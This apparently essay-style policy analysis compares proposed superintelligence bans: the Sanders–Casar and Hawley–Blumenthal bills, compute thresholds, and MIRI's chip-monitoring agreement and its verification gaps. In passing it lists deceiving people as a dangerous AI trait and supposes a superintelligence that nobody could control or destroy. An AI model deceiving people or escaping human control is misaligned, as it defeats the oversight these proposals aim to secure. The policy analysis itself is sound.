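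So the bill would probably ban the best existing products as well as a future superintelligence. Its sponsors could answer that "automate" means taking over the whole research process, and today's models do only part of it. Casar also says the bill would not pause all AI. But a company's lawyers would have to take the broad reading seriously, because the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A person could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill is evidence for Dean Ball's prediction that any legal definition would cover systems people want.

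The older bans didn't have precise definitions either. The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of forbidden germs, and the laser protocol depends on what a weapon's designers intended. A law on superintelligence could also consider purpose. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies say they want to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks, so proving intent would be easy at first. But companies could stop saying so once building such systems was illegal, much as the Army described its rifle laser as a device for use against optics. A purpose test would also miss a company that built a superintelligence while trying to build a better coding assistant.

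### Measuring computing power, ability or behaviour

Lawmakers can avoid some of these arguments by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Sanders–Casar bill's temporary pause, for example, would cover systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to the unofficial bill tracker Congress Docket.

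| What the law measures | Examples | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's proposed limit), 10²⁵ (Sanders–Casar pause), 10²⁶ (Hawley–Blumenthal tests) | Officials can apply it before training starts | Developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability |
| Ability | Beating people at most tasks | It is closest to what people fear | Nobody can test a system until it exists |
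| Dangerous traits | Deceiving people, hacking, speeding up AI research | It identifies specific hazards | Products already on sale have some of them |

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a developer who stayed just below a limit of 10²⁶ operations could then build what takes nearly 10²⁸ today. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill tries to deal with this by letting the energy secretary propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A training limit also doesn't cover improvements that come from running a trained model for longer on each answer.

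A legal test based on a system's abilities describes the danger better, but officials could apply it only after a system had those abilities, which is too late. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, the new agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If the sponsors are right that nobody could control such a system, officials might not be able to destroy it. Scher and colleagues want to stop training well below any level they know to be dangerous, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

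The most workable law would probably use a computing threshold to decide which projects officials examine, and tests to decide what happens to those projects. Such a law would in effect be a licensing system, as Ball said of Tegmark's proposal.

### Where supporters could split

Max Tegmark wants to stop superintelligence and keep most other AI, but some of his potential allies want much less AI of any kind. The bill that Sanders introduced in March to halt new data centres would satisfy those allies better than Tegmark. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, defines an AI data centre as a facility used to develop or run AI models at scale. A site also counts if it draws more than 20 megawatts at peak and has either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The definition doesn't depend on whether the AI is dangerous,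 so the bill would ban a new data centre for medical software as well as one for training a superintelligence.

The summary nevertheless cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's call for a prohibition on superintelligence as support for the bill. Some people who signed that call may not have expected it to be used to support restrictions on buildings. The halt would last until Congress passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Supporters could disagree for years about which law would be good enough.

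Casar later proposed a smaller measure in an interview released on 11 November. This "skinny bill" would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he thought it might even get Republican votes.

This would put the coalition in roughly the position of the House members who had to choose between a broad and a narrow cloning ban. Someone who opposes data centres because of electricity prices or lost jobs would gain little from a ban on self-improvement. They might vote for it anyway, since they would lose nothing, or they might hold out for a broader law, because the fear of runaway AI is one of the best arguments for wider restrictions and a narrow law would weaken that argument. Coalition members who want AI to cure diseases, however, might prefer no law to one that bans every system with a precursor trait.

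A deadlock is less likely than it was over cloning, because few people who fear superintelligence would think a ban on self-improvement was immoral. But the skinny bill might not be very narrow. Sanders and Casar's existing text uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If METR is right, AI already accounts for much of the progress at one leading company, so Congress would need a definition that distinguishes a model that helps researchers from one that replaces them. Otherwise, the bill would prohibit the way the leading companies already work.

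### How MIRI's agreement would find a secret project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal is the most detailed attempt to deal with cheating. It counts as a moratorium here because it would end once certain conditions were met, such as a track record of solving alignment problems over several years. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades.

The United States and China would have to agree first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments would therefore run an executive council, recruit other countries and pressure those that refused. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

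The coalition would then have police and intelligence agencies look for the world's AI chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

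Inside those facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but engineers would try to develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices so that later inspections could be less frequent. Training runs using more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

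The chip limit protects against the largest training runs much better than against unapproved medium-sized ones. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and in practice a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, someone using 16 unmonitored chips, which the limit allows, would need about four years to finish a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to finish an unapproved run of 10²².

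Better algorithms could let those smaller runs produce more capable models, so the agreement also restricts research. Governments would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest someone had done illegal research.

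### What the inspectors could miss

Large training runs would be easier to detect than the usual comparison with germ weapons suggests. Frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so a government would struggle to hide a new project on that scale if inspectors already knew where most of these chips were.

Ideas are much easier to hide. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the computing power needed for a given ability about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A small group could work on a similar advance without a large data centre. A different approach to AI might need far less computing power, and then finding every chip would not be enough. Whistleblowers could help, but they might come forward years too late, as with the Soviet germ programme.

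The agreement may also have come too late. It mainly restricts training, because Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 that existing models were safe enough to keep running. They warned that this would stop being true once AI could substantially automate AI development, and that governments would then need more invasive controls on how people used finished models. METR's November estimate suggests that the leading companies are close to this point and may have already passed it.

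Detection doesn't stop a country that cheats openly. The agreement would leave existing chips in place, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training. Other countries could impose sanctions and then try to disrupt the project by other means, but they might have little time. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give everyone a decade's warning. Scher and colleagues rejected that option because it would also sacrifice the benefits of current AI.

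### The cost and who would pay it

The germ arsenal and the rifle laser each cost the American government millions of dollars, while Nvidia alone was worth trillions by 2025.

Who bears the losses matters as well as how large they are. A ban might make everyone slightly safer, but few people would devote themselves to winning that benefit. The companies that would lose know who they are, and each has enough at stake to pay for lobbyists. No American company sold germ weapons, and backers of the AI industry's main political committees have promised far more money than the Army ever spent on its rifle laser. Many ordinary savers also own shares in AI companies through pension funds, and losing money could turn them against a ban they had supported in principle.

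Tegmark answers that a ban would leave useful AI alone, and MIRI's proposal is meant to do that. It would let people keep using existing models and explicitly exempts specialized uses such as self-driving cars. Although it comes from some of the people most worried about AI, the proposal may restrict existing products less than the Sanders–Casar bill, whose list of forbidden traits has no comparable exemption for models already in use.

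I find this reply convincing about today's services but not about the industry's value. Investors pay for the products they expect companies to build later, and MIRI's limit would stop much of that work. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two capable models from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and both would be over the limit. A company could keep selling such a model but could not train a replacement on the same scale, perhaps for decades. Patients would also lose any treatments that only a more capable general system could have discovered.

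Scher and colleagues admit most of this. They list lost benefits, harm to industry and financial markets, and the end of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

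Some of the companies' leaders might accept a universal halt even though they won't stop alone. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Even an enormous economic loss could be worth accepting to someone who believes that, but it would be much harder to justify for Ball, who thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely.

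### What Washington and Beijing have said

A country that bans superintelligence could also lose ground to a rival, depending on whether the rival stops too. Even if both stop, a government that believes it is winning the race, as Trump does, has more to lose than the country behind it. When Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, Sanders called on Trump to cooperate with the Chinese leader in restricting AI, and he wanted a superintelligence ban to be one of the restrictions.

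After the U.S.-China summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These resemble the early stages of MIRI's plan, which begins with transparency and confidence-building because neither side would accept the full agreement at once. But an incident channel only helps governments talk after something has gone wrong, and doesn't limit what either country may build.

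The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control". Taken literally, the Chinese phrase would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control, but either government could easily evade it by insisting that its own system was under control.

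Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a country could honour it and still train a superintelligence.
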